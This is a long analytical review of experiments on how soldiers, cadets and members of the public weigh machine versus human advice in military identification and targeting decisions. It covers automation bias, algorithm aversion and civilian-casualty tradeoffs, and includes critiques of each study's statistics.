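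The researchers' observations are more informative. The students mostly ignored the instructions and shot as they saw fit, while the soldiers and officer trainees waited for the full command. All the soldiers said aloud when they recognised that they should not shoot, but some shot anyway. In one scenario, the machine told participants to fire a heavy machine gun at an enemy within 1,000 metres of friendly troops, and those with training recognised that they should hold fire. This scenario is the only part of the experiment that resembles a decision about collateral damage, and the paper doesn't report how many participants fired.

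Camacho and colleagues conclude that training matters more than who gives the order. That may be right, but students and soldiers differed in accuracy by only about half a target per block, and the study included only four soldiers. The robot also failed to recognise the spoken cue in 96 of 252 missions, which confounded the comparison between advisers. Workload was lowest with the robot according to the abstract, but highest according to part of the results. The study began as a class project, and Camacho and colleagues call it a pilot.

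Its participants could see the targets while they decided, unlike those in the overtrust experiments. This may be why the students felt free to ignore the instructions, but the two tasks differed in so many other ways that the comparison is only suggestive.

### Unidentified bystanders without a machine

Operators may also make assumptions about bystanders before they receive any advice. Danielson, Conway and Vonasch (2024), in *What I don't know can hurt you*, examined these assumptions in five studies with a total of 2,204 people, none of whom received advice from a machine. In the basic scenario, an American pilot in Iraq can bomb a farmhouse where an ISIS fighter makes chemical weapons. A second person inside would also die. Participants said whether the pilot should bomb the house.

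In the first survey, in 2016, 24% of Americans endorsed the bombing when the second person was an innocent civilian and 78% when he was another ISIS soldier. When they knew nothing about him, 59% endorsed it. A repeat in 2020 found a similar pattern, and 49% endorsed the bombing when the second person was unidentified.

One explanation is that people assumed he was an enemy. When the researchers asked 93 Americans, 61% thought he belonged to ISIS, and on average they put the probability at 58%. The average was 71% among those who favoured bombing and 46% among those who opposed it. The assumption may have led people to favour bombing, or they may have adopted it to justify a choice they had made.

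In another study, the researchers themselves told participants how likely the bystander was to be an enemy. Support for bombing rose with that probability, but about 30% of participants favoured bombing even when he was certainly a civilian. Many people accepted his death as a consequence of killing the target, whether he was an enemy or a civilian.

The tendency to assume that a bystander is an enemy is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. A third study compared the ISIS scenario with a war between two invented countries. Only about half of the participants said that the bystander was a combatant, although their average probability estimates, 56% and 57%, were significantly above 50%. In a British sample, 37% thought that he belonged to ISIS, the average estimate was 52%, and only 33% endorsed the bombing. The British participants were also less inclined to support "total war", the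 view that civilians are legitimate targets, which Danielson and colleagues suggest as a reason for the difference.

It is also unclear why 50% should count as the unbiased answer, since a person in a house with an ISIS weapons maker might well be an associate. The paper responds to this objection with a further study, in which changing how close the bystander was to the fighter made no difference. A better standard is the legal presumption that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. Under that presumption, an attacker who puts the probability at 50% and so stops counting the bystander as a civilian has already made a mistake.

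The participants were members of the public who judged what a pilot should do and controlled no weapon themselves. The paper reports some evidence that people with ties to the military were more likely to endorse bombing the unidentified person, but it also raises the possibility that trained decision-makers would be either more or less willing to strike.

### A wrong label on an unknown person

The assumption about bystanders could make a wrong recommendation more dangerous, though this is an inference from the two sets of experiments that neither paper tested. An operator who half suspects that an unknown person is an enemy may treat a machine's "enemy" label as independent confirmation. In the overtrust experiments, even random agreement raised people's confidence by 16 points, and a more confident operator has less reason to look again.

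Suppose an operator puts the probability that a bystander is an enemy at 58%, the average in Danielson and colleagues' American sample. The software labels him an enemy, and the operator believes that it is right 80% of the time about both enemies and civilians. By Bayes' rule, the probability should rise to

(0.58 × 0.8) / (0.58 × 0.8 + 0.42 × 0.2) ≈ 85%.

If the label is random, it tells the operator nothing, and the operator's probability estimate should stay at 58%. In the study that stated the probabilities, each additional percentage point multiplied the odds of endorsing the bombing by about 1.02. On that basis, a rise from 58% to 85% would increase endorsement from roughly 44% to 57%. These figures come from survey answers about an imagined pilot, so they show only how the two errors could add up.

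The danger would probably be greatest when the operator has no idea who the bystander is. Participants in the overtrust experiments resisted switching to "enemy" once they had judged a site civilian, so an operator who has seen a man herding goats may be harder to mislead. A good machine could also counter the assumption. If the software in the example labelled the bystander a civilian, the operator's estimate should fall from 58% to about 26%.

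Software that recommends a strike without mentioning the bystander might also do harm, because the operator would have no label to dispute and might assume that anyone near the target is an enemy.

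## West Point cadets and the public with a machine or a human analyst

A survey experiment at the US Military Academy at West Point included military participants and a human adviser, which the overtrust experiments lacked. In May 2025, 236 cadets identified aircraft, received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. Researchers from Georgetown University, the University of Pennsylvania and the academy published the results in April 2026. The cadets followed the algorithm's wrong advice less than half as often as a comparison group of young members of the public, and neither group discounted advice because it came from a machine. But the cadets were also much better at the task, so it is hard to tell whether their knowledge of AI explains why they followed wrong advice less often.

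### Friend or enemy

The task came from an earlier survey. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, which they could tell from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail.

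After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, participants identified ten more aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. The aircraft's features were partly hidden in the first five rounds, and one feature was completely hidden in the last five. A "team member" then gave a second opinion on each answer, and participants could keep or change their answer, but in about one in nine rounds the team could not be reached and the first answer stood.

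The program randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it was right or wrong, and whether the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" on such aircraft or as still being tested and trained. Because the program gave right and wrong advice equally often, even the advisers described as extensively tested were right only half the time.

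Participants only identified aircraft, and every answer was either right or wrong. They never decided whether to shoot, and there were no bystanders. The task therefore resembles part of the test of distinction but does not involve proportionality.

### Why the comparison group has 702 people

The West Point researchers did not survey the public again. They took Horowitz and Kahn's data, collected in 2022, and kept only people who were 25 or younger and had attended university. That left 702 of the 9,000. The two groups are close in age but differ in other ways:

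| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 | 702 |
| Year of survey | 2025 | 2022 |
| Average age | 22.8 | 22.1 |
| Women | 28% | 57% |
| Science or engineering education | 59% | 36% |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| AI background index (0–1) | 0.41 | 0.25 |

The public group also came from nine countries, while the cadets all attended one selective American academy. Chatbots such as ChatGPT came into wide use between the two surveys. The researchers accept that this probably raised the cadets' scores for AI background, but argue that it doesn't matter for the main comparison because recognising a wing tip requires no knowledge of technology. This argument holds for the first answer but is less convincing for the second, since three years of using chatbots could well change how people respond to an algorithm's advice.

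The biggest difference is in the practice scores. With two possible answers, guessing gives 50%, so the public group did hardly better than chance even with no time limit and nothing hidden. Some may have found the task too hard and others may not have tried. The cadets had more reason to make an effort, because their course director had invited them to take part and gave a small course credit for finishing. (Of the 529 cadets invited, 45% completed the survey.)

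### How often people changed their answers

The researchers report these rates of switching:

| Adviser | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI algorithm | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Extensively tested and trained | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Still being tested and trained | 4.6% | 11.4% |

Their summary statistics show overall switching rates about twice as high, 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, a discrepancy they do not explain. In both sets of figures, cadets switched a little over half as often as the public.

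These rates include rounds in which the adviser agreed with the participant, so they look lower than the reversal rates of 58% and 67% in the overtrust experiments, which cover only disagreements. The adviser disagreed in about half the rounds here, so even on the higher figures, the public changed at most 46% of the answers that the adviser disputed, and the cadets at most 28%.

Cadets and the public each responded to a human adviser and an algorithm with no significant difference, so this comparison gave no evidence of algorithm aversion in either group.

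The cadets switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had completed its testing (p < .001), while the public group barely reacted to the description. Tested and untested advisers were equally inaccurate, so the description was uninformative. The researchers take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It was sensible given what they had been told, but it also suggests that a reassuring label can make trained people defer to a bad system.

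### Less automation bias

To measure automation bias, the researchers counted how often participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one on the algorithm's advice. They used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check all three features themselves. Cadets made this error in 3.9% of these rounds with algorithmic advice, and the public in 9.0%, a significant difference.

These percentages seem to include rounds in which the algorithm was right and could not have misled anyone. The researchers analysed the rounds with wrong advice separately, adjusting for age, sex, practice score, AI background and attitudes to AI. They estimated that cadets followed 8.3% of the wrong advice (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and the public 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%).

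The real gap may be even larger, because wrong advice can mislead only people whose first answer was right, and more of the cadets' first answers were probably right. If the practice scores are a rough guide to first answers, cadets abandoned a right answer about 10% of the time when the algorithm contradicted it, and the public did so about 35% of the time.

However, the gap may have little to do with attitudes to machines. A cadet who clearly saw the wing tips has a reason to reject a wrong label, while someone who guessed has no such reason and may sensibly prefer the opinion of an adviser with at least some training. The cadets' advantage remained after the adjustment for practice scores, which suggests that skill is not the whole explanation. But a score based on five two-way choices is a crude measure of one person's skill, with a standard error of about 20 percentage points, so the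 adjustment probably removed only part of the effect of skill.

### Why the aversion figures say little

The researchers also report that "algorithm aversion", which they define as failing to follow an algorithm's correct advice, was about equally common among cadets (44.4%) and the public (45.1%). This measure does not compare the algorithm with a human adviser. The researchers conclude that people reject an algorithm's correct advice far more often than they accept its wrong advice.

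The reported figures suggest a problem with the count. The cadets' rate is 229 out of 516 rounds, and 516 is close to the number of easier rounds in which the design would have given them algorithmic advice. The advice was right in about half of those, or about 258. If the cadets rejected correct advice in 229 of those 258 rounds, they rejected it 89% of the time, and their first answer must have been wrong in all 229. That is not credible for people who got 77% right during practice.

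The count makes sense if it includes every round where the advice was right and the participant did not switch, even if their first answer was already right. A cadet who identified every aircraft correctly would then be counted as averse to the algorithm each time it agreed with her. If this reading is correct, the near-identical percentages cannot show whether cadets were more or less willing than the public to accept a correction. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer.

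So the cadets showed less automation bias, and there is no good evidence that they showed more aversion.

### Knowledge of AI and the nine-country curve

Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall as people learn more about it. People who know nothing about AI would distrust it, those who know a little would overestimate both the technology and their own understanding, and those who know a lot would recognise its limits. This resembles the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident about it.

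The researchers measured AI background with an index that combined familiarity (such as following news about AI), experience (such as programming or using AI applications) and two quiz questions. Their statistical model predicts that people with the lowest score switch their decisions on an algorithm's advice 20% of the time. The predicted rate rises to 25% for people with more background, then falls to 16% at the top of the scale.

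The data support the rise better than the fall. Half the participants scored below 0.20 on the index and three-quarters below about 0.31, so few people had a strong background in AI. Only 25 of about 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly. Judging by the published coefficients, the 16% is the model's prediction for a perfect score of 1, which nobody achieved. At 0.86, the highest score in the summary statistics, the model predicts about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background in AI.

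A lower switching rate also does not necessarily mean better judgement. Half the advice was right, so someone who never switched would have missed many corrections. Horowitz and Kahn have more direct evidence of judgement for participants who did badly during practice. Among those with the least AI background, about 50% of the relevant switches improved the answer, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most.

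The West Point researchers place the cadets further along the curve, past the point of greatest over-reliance. This fits the raw averages in the nine-country data, where switching peaked at an index score of around 0.2. But in the model that adjusts for age, education and other differences, the peak is at

1.289 / (2 × 1.547) ≈ 0.42,

where the two numbers are the sizes of the model's coefficients for the index and its square. The cadets' average was 0.41, or about 0.39 with the weights used in the original index. On the adjusted curve they should therefore have been among the people most inclined to follow the algorithm, yet they followed it much less than the public. (The comparison is approximate, because the newer index also counts a science or engineering degree as experience.)

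The researchers' analysis of wrong advice also does not support the idea that knowing more about AI protected the cadets. AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice, and the difference between cadets and the public persisted after the analysis accounted for background. The analysis allowed only for a steady increase or decrease with background, so it could have missed a rise and fall. Still, if knowledge had protected the cadets, one would expect some sign of it.

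Attitudes toward AI are another possible explanation. Among the public, people who thought AI was more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets, those who disagreed were ahead by 7 points. But the cadets' overall trust in AI was slightly higher than the public's, and overall trust did not predict errors.

### Whether training made the difference

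The experiment could not show that training caused the difference between cadets and the public, because it included no untrained cadets and did not measure cadets before and after training. The cadets may have differed from the public before they arrived at West Point. The researchers say the cause is beyond the scope of their paper, although their conclusion also suggests that education can reduce such biases. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presented the result as evidence that training works.

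In a better test, researchers would assign some cadets at random to a course on AI errors and give the rest the course later. They would also have to check whether trained cadets still accept correct advice, since a course that only made cadets less willing to change their minds would also reduce automation bias.

Training is only one possible remedy. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines accidents with cars, airliners and American air-defence systems, and also recommends changes to design and organisational processes.

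### From a survey to a targeting cell

Horowitz and Kahn defended using members of the public by arguing that there was no reason to expect people who identify aircraft for a living to behave differently. The cadets' results weaken that argument, since the cadets differed from the public in both skill and deference. Cadets may not be good stand-ins for working officers either. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

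The cadets' task also differed from that of officers in a targeting cell. The cadets had two possible answers and three visible features to check, whereas an officer may be unable to inspect the evidence behind a label. They judged only ten aircraft and gave their own answer before seeing any advice. An officer who has seen a system perform well for months may stop checking it, as participants in the artillery-pairing experiment did when the advice was always right. The survey could not detect errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

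Risk to bystanders could make officers less willing to follow a machine's advice. For *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Lushenko surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, varying the features of hypothetical AI systems to see which affected trust. The officers trusted AI more when its purpose was not lethal and when people kept some control, and they weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against mission success. The survey measured attitudes to AI in strategic decisions, not responses to advice about a target. But an abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reports that Israeli personnel using a replica of a targeting system were reluctant to follow its advice, especially when collateral damage was high. The low rate of automation bias at West Point cannot show how cadets would respond to a recommendation that might kill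 civilians.

Officers may also have less freedom than survey participants to reject advice. The West Point researchers note that standard procedures could instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An officer following such a procedure might approve a wrong target despite doubting it, and a test of her own susceptibility to automation bias would not reveal this danger.

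## Israeli personnel using a replica of a targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a targeting system to decide on strikes. They were less willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from the system than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if collateral damage would be high. More detailed information narrowed the gap. Cadets at West Point, by contrast, changed their answers about equally often for an algorithm and for a human analyst, but they were only identifying aircraft and there were no bystanders.

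The results are evidence against the common assumption that officers will approve whatever a machine proposes. They do not show that the participants trusted the machine the right amount. Explanations that lead officers to approve more strikes could also lead to more civilian deaths, even if every extra strike is lawful.

### The replica and the decision

According to the abstract, which Schneier reproduces, the researchers reconstructed the interface and functions of a real decision-support system that a military uses for targeting. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* (2025), a project description written before the results, outlines an experimental survey of military personnel. Participants would make simulated decisions and assess intelligence about a target, supplied by either an AI or human analysts.

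According to the University of Haifa, the researchers considered two possibilities. Decision-makers might defer to the AI because it seems objective and efficient, or they might prefer human assessments because the AI has limitations and it is unclear who is accountable for its mistakes.

This task is closer to a real strike decision than most of the earlier ones. The Israeli participants judged a case for a strike that a person or a machine had already prepared, and decided whether the target was worth the expected harm to civilians. These experiments also compared machine advice with human advice, which the Belgian and overtrust experiments did not.

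A replica can reproduce what an operator sees, but it is much harder to reproduce what an operator has learned from months of using the system. An operator who has seen it mistake a civilian for a fighter, or find a launcher that analysts missed, has reason to trust it less or more. A survey participant has to rely on general beliefs about such software. In Israel, those beliefs may come largely from press reports about targeting systems in Gaza, which the project description also mentions.

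### More willing to trust a human source

*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky 2026), a Carnegie Endowment essay by one of the three researchers, reports that participants approved strikes more readily when human officers supplied the intelligence, and that this preference was greatest when collateral damage was high. The study's abstract describes the evidence of algorithm aversion as strong. Both give the direction of the effect but no approval rates, so neither shows how many strikes would go ahead or be called off if the intelligence came from a different source.

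A large sample can provide strong evidence of a small effect, and this sample is many times larger than the Belgian ones. Suppose each experiment had about 1,000 participants, half of whom saw each source, and each person made one decision. The standard error of the gap in approval between the two sources would be at most about 3 percentage points, and the experiment could reliably detect a gap of about 9 points. Showing that the gap depends on collateral damage would be harder. If half of each group saw a high-damage case and half a low-damage case, the difference between the two gaps would have a standard error of about 6 points. Several decisions per person would make both estimates more precise.

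The word "especially" also needs supporting numbers. Suppose that naming a machine as the source always halves the odds of approval. If 95% of participants approve a low-damage strike on a human officer's recommendation, about 90.5% approve it on a machine's, a gap of 4.5 points. If 50% approve a high-damage strike on the officer's recommendation, 33% approve it on the machine's, a gap of 17 points. The second gap is almost four times as large, although the effect on the odds is the same, because nearly everyone approves the low-damage strike whichever source recommends it.

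The gap in percentage points is the measure that matters for bystanders, because it determines how many strikes happen. But a larger gap does not by itself show that danger to civilians makes people more suspicious of machines.

### Why caution about a machine could be reasonable

An officer could behave like these participants without any special dislike of machines. Let *M* be the military advantage of a strike if the intelligence is right, *C* the expected harm to civilians, and *p* the officer's estimate of the probability that the intelligence is right. If the officer could put *M* and *C* on one scale, and approved a strike only when the expected advantage exceeded the harm, the condition would be *pM* > *C*, or

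*p* > *C*/*M*.

Suppose the officer believes that human analysts are right 90% of the time and the machine 80% of the time. When the harm is half the advantage, *p* has to exceed 50%, and both sources meet that threshold. When the harm is 85% of the advantage, *p* has to exceed 85%, and only the human analysts meet it. The officer trusts the machine slightly less in every case, but this affects the decision only when many civilians are at risk.

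The law does not reduce proportionality to a calculation like this, and few officers would make one. But the example shows that the observed pattern could come from sensible caution. Whether the pattern was a mistake depends on whether the machine is less accurate than the analysts and whether the officer can know this.

Officers also have reasons to prefer a human analyst to an equally accurate machine. They can ask the analyst why she is sure, hear her hesitate, and hold her to account afterwards. If she has already considered the civilians nearby, her recommendation may include a second judgement on whether the strike is proportionate, while a machine's may include only a match between a name and a list. A preference for human intelligence therefore does not establish an irrational dislike of machines, which the word "aversion" suggests.

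### High stakes and deference

Researchers disagree about how high stakes affect people's reliance on machines. Shereshevsky says that people in high-risk settings are often reluctant to rely on machines, and he criticises legal and ethical writers for overlooking this. Bode argues, in a paper on human agency in the military, that high stakes and stress strengthen automation bias.

The Israeli result supports Shereshevsky's view for one kind of stake, the expected harm to civilians. If an officer doubts the machine and many people are standing near the target, holding fire looks like the cautious choice. But if the machine reports a rocket launcher aimed at the officer's own base, holding fire could be reckless, and the same doubt might not stop a strike. The two views may therefore both be right, but about different dangers. An experiment could test this by varying the danger to civilians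 and the danger to the officer's own side separately.

The result is also the opposite of what one would expect if people took less care when they could blame a machine. The Australian Army Research Centre describes this pessimistic view, on which personnel will be less careful if they can blame their technological aids when something goes wrong. If that were so, the Israeli participants should have approved more strikes with the machine, especially strikes likely to go badly for civilians. However, they could also have blamed a human intelligence officer, perhaps more convincingly, so comparing the two sources does not show how much care they would have taken with nobody else to blame.

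### No evidence of automation bias

Shereshevsky writes that the study found no evidence of automation bias in this context. But algorithm aversion does not rule out automation bias, because participants who approved fewer of the machine's targets than of the analysts' may still have approved too many of both.

The abstract and the essay describe comparisons between sources and between amounts of information, which cannot show whether participants' trust was justified. To test that, researchers would need to include recommendations that were wrong by a standard fixed in advance. For example, the system might name one man when the evidence on the screen points to another, or estimate two civilian deaths next to a photograph of a full school playground. Researchers could then measure justified trust by how much more often participants approved sound recommendations than unsound ones.

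Proportionality has no agreed correct answer, so refusing a strike does not necessarily mean that a participant trusted the machine too little. The participant may believe everything on the screen and still think that six expected civilian deaths are too many. Comparing machine advice with human advice helps distinguish this objection from distrust of the machine, because a participant who holds it should refuse the strike whichever source recommends it.

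Shereshevsky complains that legal writers have repeated the assumption that people rubber-stamp machine advice so often that it could become conventional wisdom before anyone knows whether it is true. His complaint is fair up to a point, but other experiments have found people following wrong advice from machines, including Belgian cadets and officers who accepted some obviously wrong suggestions about whether to bomb. The Israeli study shows that deference to a machine is not inevitable, but it doesn't show that deference is rare, and Shereshevsky says that readers should treat a single study with caution.

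### How more information closed the gap

According to the abstract, the researchers also found that "explainable AI" features, which show users some of the basis for a recommendation, reduced algorithm aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluations. Shereshevsky makes a stronger claim in the essay, writing that more detailed information eliminated the gap between the human and machine sources.

Both descriptions could be accurate if the gap shrank until it was no longer statistically significant. A gap of 4 points with a standard error of 3 is not significant, but it is compatible with a true gap of 10 points. Good evidence that explanations had eliminated the gap would be an estimate close to zero with a narrow confidence interval.

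A pseudonymous commenter on Schneier's post, citing the paper's figures, says that both experiments compared an AI with human analysts and that the second added explanatory data, with three pieces of source data in each scenario. If this second-hand account is right, and every participant in the second experiment received the extra data, then the effect of explanation can only be estimated by comparing the two experiments. Any other difference between them, such as who took part or what was in the news that month, could also have changed the gap. Randomly assigning participants within one experiment to see the data or not would avoid this problem.

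It also matters which approval rate changed. Suppose that without the extra data, participants approve 60% of the targets recommended by human analysts and 45% of those recommended by the machine. The gap disappears if approval of the machine's targets rises to 60%, which means more strikes, or if participants become more critical of the analysts and approve only 45% of their targets, which means fewer. In both cases, a summary could truthfully say that information eliminated algorithm aversion.

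"Explainable AI" can mean an account of how the software reached its result, such as which factors raised a man's score, or the underlying evidence, such as an intercepted call or a photograph of him at a weapons store. If the replica mainly added evidence, participants may have approved more strikes because they had better reasons to believe that the target was genuine. They might also have assumed from the start that a human officer had such evidence and that the machine did not. In that case, much of the original aversion was a response to missing information, which would help explain why it disappeared when the information was supplied.

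### When more approval means more civilian deaths

Lower aversion can improve decisions or worsen them, depending on which extra recommendations people accept. In an invented example, a system recommends 100 strikes, of which 80 are right (the target is lawful and the harm is not excessive) and 20 are wrong. On average, a right strike kills two civilians and a wrong one kills three, including anyone the system mistook for a fighter. Officers who see no explanation approve half of the right strikes and half of the wrong ones. The table compares them with officers who see one of two kinds of explanation.

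| | Right strikes approved | Wrong strikes approved | All strikes | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40 | 10 | 50 | 110 |
| Explanation that only reassures | 56 | 14 | 70 | 154 |
| Explanation that exposes errors | 68 | 2 | 70 | 142 |

Both explanations raise approval from 50% to 70%. A study that measured only approval would find them equally good at reducing aversion, even though one adds four wrong strikes and the other prevents eight.

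Even the explanation that exposes errors leads to more civilian deaths than no explanation. With it, officers approve eight fewer wrong strikes but 28 more right ones, and each right strike kills two civilians. The added strikes therefore kill 56 civilians, so total deaths would fall only if the wrong strikes killed more than seven each on average. An explanation can improve officers' judgement and make each strike more likely to be lawful, yet still increase the number of civilians killed.

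The extra strikes might be worth it if they stop attacks that would have killed more people. That depends on the value of the targets, which has to be argued separately. The argument is much more plausible for launchers about to fire than for low-ranking fighters asleep at home.

The abstract's mention of more thoughtful evaluations may therefore matter more than the fall in aversion. If it means that participants became better at telling strong cases from weak ones, the explanations worked more like those in the last row of the table. If it means that participants took longer, felt more certain or gave more reasons, the explanations could belong in either row, because people can think carefully about three pieces of evidence and still be misled by all three.

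A second commenter under Schneier's post raises a related problem, that an analyst who sees some of a system's inputs cannot tell whether others have been left out. A display could show a man's calls to a known commander and omit that the commander is his brother-in-law. Software that selects the evidence most favourable to its own recommendation would probably raise approval, especially when the omitted evidence would have shown that the recommendation was wrong. A safer display would have to include the strongest evidence against the strike. Researchers could test this by showing some participants only the favourable evidence and others both kinds, and comparing how often each group approved wrong strikes.

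### War, scrutiny and self-image

The most obvious objection is that a survey does not reproduce the conditions of war. Reports from Gaza describe very brief human checks, and a third commenter under Schneier's post finds it odd that the paper reports strong aversion while also mentioning reports of approvals in as little as 20 seconds. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that such hurried reviews are probably due to a mix of automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets, and tired analysts. Survey participants have no quota to meet for a superior and have not worked all night.

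The two sets of observations can both be accurate, because an officer may prefer human intelligence and still approve the machine's targets in seconds when her unit expects it. The survey measures how she is inclined to decide when the choice is hers, but her orders and workload determine how much that inclination affects her decisions in practice.

It is less clear whether a faster tempo would reduce the aversion, because experiments disagree about whether time pressure makes people follow bad advice. A faster tempo is more likely to make explanations less useful. An officer with 20 seconds would have less than seven seconds to read each of three pieces of source data, and no time left for the decision.

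The researchers respond to the criticism that the study is artificial mainly by pointing to the replica, which the abstract describes as high-fidelity. This is a good answer to the objection that people respond differently to a vague paragraph about "an AI" than to a working display, but it does not address the lack of pressure in the study. Shereshevsky acknowledges that the study has clear limitations and calls for more research on the conditions that make people rely on AI more or less.

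Participants may also have wanted to protect their own image or the army's. If this lowered approval of strikes that would kill civilians equally for both sources, the gap between them would stay roughly the same. It would be a more serious problem if it affected the two sources differently. Critics have accused Israeli officers of rubber-stamping a machine's targets, so an officer who wants to look responsible has a particular reason to reject the machine's advice. That reason is strongest when many civilians would die, which is also when the researchers found the most aversion to the machine.

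Random assignment would not remove this bias, because the bias would depend on which source a participant was assigned to see. Showing each participant only one source would help, since people who never see the alternative are less likely to guess that the study is about trust in machines. Observing what officers do, such as how long they examine the evidence or whether they ask for another drone pass, would help more than asking only what they would approve.

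### Who the participants were

Israel has conscription and a large reserve force, so a sample of "military personnel" could include career intelligence officers, conscripts who drive lorries, and reservists who spend most of the year in civilian jobs. If few of the participants had approved a strike, the study would be better evidence about soldiers in general than about targeting officers. The West Point results suggest that this distinction could matter, since the cadets differed from the public in skill and in how often they followed wrong advice.

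Recruitment would not bias the comparison between sources within the sample if the researchers assigned the sources at random, but it could affect the overall approval rate. According to the first commenter's summary, approval was higher among men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary. The abstract says more generally that trust in the system varied with individual predispositions. A unit that has just lost several of its members might therefore approve many more strikes than the survey average, even with the same software.

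The date of the experiment may matter for the same reason, since vengefulness presumably rises and falls with events, and attitudes to AI change as people use it more. Repeating the experiment in another army, or in Israel after some years of peace, would show how much the result depends on the country and the date.

### Machine intelligence under a human name

In the experiments, intelligence came from either a person or a machine, but in practice an officer may receive a mixture of the two. Software might connect a phone number to a building, an analyst might add two older reports and write a summary, and the officer might then read a recommendation with the analyst's name on it. According to RUSI's summary, the Israeli military responded to the press reports by saying that its system only manages intelligence and outputs only correlations in the data. If that is accurate, the officer who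 approves the strike receives the recommendation from a person, and participants were more willing to approve strikes in that condition.

Algorithm aversion would then protect bystanders only if the analyst shared it. An analyst who accepts the software's correlation without much checking passes it on with more authority than the software alone would have given it. An army could even raise approval rates, deliberately or not, by having a person sign the machine's output. A third version of the experiment could test this by telling some participants that an officer had prepared the intelligence with a decision-support system, and by including some cases in which the officer had missed a mistake by the system.

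## Soldiers and cadets in simulations and field exercises

The Israeli personnel worked with a replica of a real targeting system, but without the pressure of war. Other researchers have tried to make decisions more realistic by using live actors, filmed threats, months of work with an adviser or a flight simulator. In an Australian experiment, AI labels on a gunner's screen made no measurable difference to whether cadets fired correctly. In an American experiment, about half the cadets changed a moral judgement after advice from a robot or a person, and nearly all of those changed it again when the adviser recommended the opposite. The cadets in these two experiments did not have to decide whether to strike a target with bystanders beside it.

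### A pilot with a live camera

*The Ethics of Vision AI on the Battlefield* (Molloy, Huybers and colleagues, 2023) describes an Australian pilot study in which role players acted out battlefield scenes with weapons and protected symbols. A camera on a disabled remote weapon filmed them, and vision AI, software that finds objects in images, labelled what it found in the video. An operator elsewhere watched the labelled video and decided whether to press a disabled firing button.

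Their poster gives expected outcomes but no sample size or results. The team's later paper mentions only that the pilot suggested "some influence" of the labels on moral decisions and that the researchers wanted to follow it with a more controlled experiment.

They had good reason to want one. The poster warns that vision AI can fail to recognise weapons painted in unusual colours, and armies paint rifles to make them harder to see. The software and the operator may therefore both miss a camouflaged rifle in the same trial. The operator would then seem to have followed the software's wrong label, even if she never read it. A live role player may also raise his rifle faster in one performance than in the next. It is unclear whether either problem affected the pilot study, but a small effect in such a study would be hard to interpret.

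### Filmed threats and choice modelling

For the follow-up, the team filmed the role players and added imitation labels afterwards, to show the same kind of scene with a correct label, a wrong label or none. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues report in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* that the participants were 81 cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Fifty-four took part in August 2024 and the other 27 in September, with clips the researchers had darkened and blurred.

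Each cadet played a gunner 500 metres from a checkpoint, covering colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. According to the briefing, civilians in the area also carried weapons, so a weapon alone did not identify an enemy. Cadets could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. They aimed a crosshair with a mouse and clicked to shoot, or held fire until the clip ended after about 20 seconds.

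The clips came in two series. In one, a person in military or civilian clothes came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera. In the other, a man or a woman with a gun or a phone walked past a colleague. Each series had 12 versions, covering every combination of features and labels, and each cadet saw six clips from each series. The researchers counted it as correct to shoot anyone who produced a rifle or gun and to spare anyone who produced a camera or phone.

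This is a choice experiment, a method from marketing. A company might show people phones that differ in price, size and battery life, and work out from their choices how much each feature matters. Here the researchers varied the features of a threat and estimated how much each one changed the odds of a correct decision. For the clear clips with a rifle or camera, with clothing and labels at their averages, the model is

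log-odds of a correct decision = 0.84 − 1.72*d*,

where *d* is −1 for a rifle and 1 for a camera. (Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.) The result is 2.56 for a rifle, or a 93% chance of being right, and −0.88 for a camera, or 29%. The same calculation for the other clips gives:

| Clips | Shot the armed person | Spared the unarmed person |
|---|---|---|
| Rifle or camera, clear | 93% | 29% |
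| Rifle or camera, blurred | 82% | 14% |
| Gun or phone, clear | 96% | 94% |
| Gun or phone, blurred | 98% | 87% |

The object in the person's hands influenced the cadets' decisions by far the most, and the camera caused most of the mistakes. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Promotion of OP 40* tentatively concludes that cadets mistook the camera's long lens for a rifle. In the blurred clips, cadets shot the person with the camera about as often as the person with the rifle.

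### No measurable effect of the labels

None of the weights for the labels was statistically significant. The overall shares of correct decisions tell the same story:

| | Correct label | No label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear clips | 78.6% | 78.2% | 75.9% |
| Blurred clips | 69.4% | 66.7% | 72.2% |

(The paper attributes these figures to the rifle-and-camera series alone, but they average to its totals for both series.)

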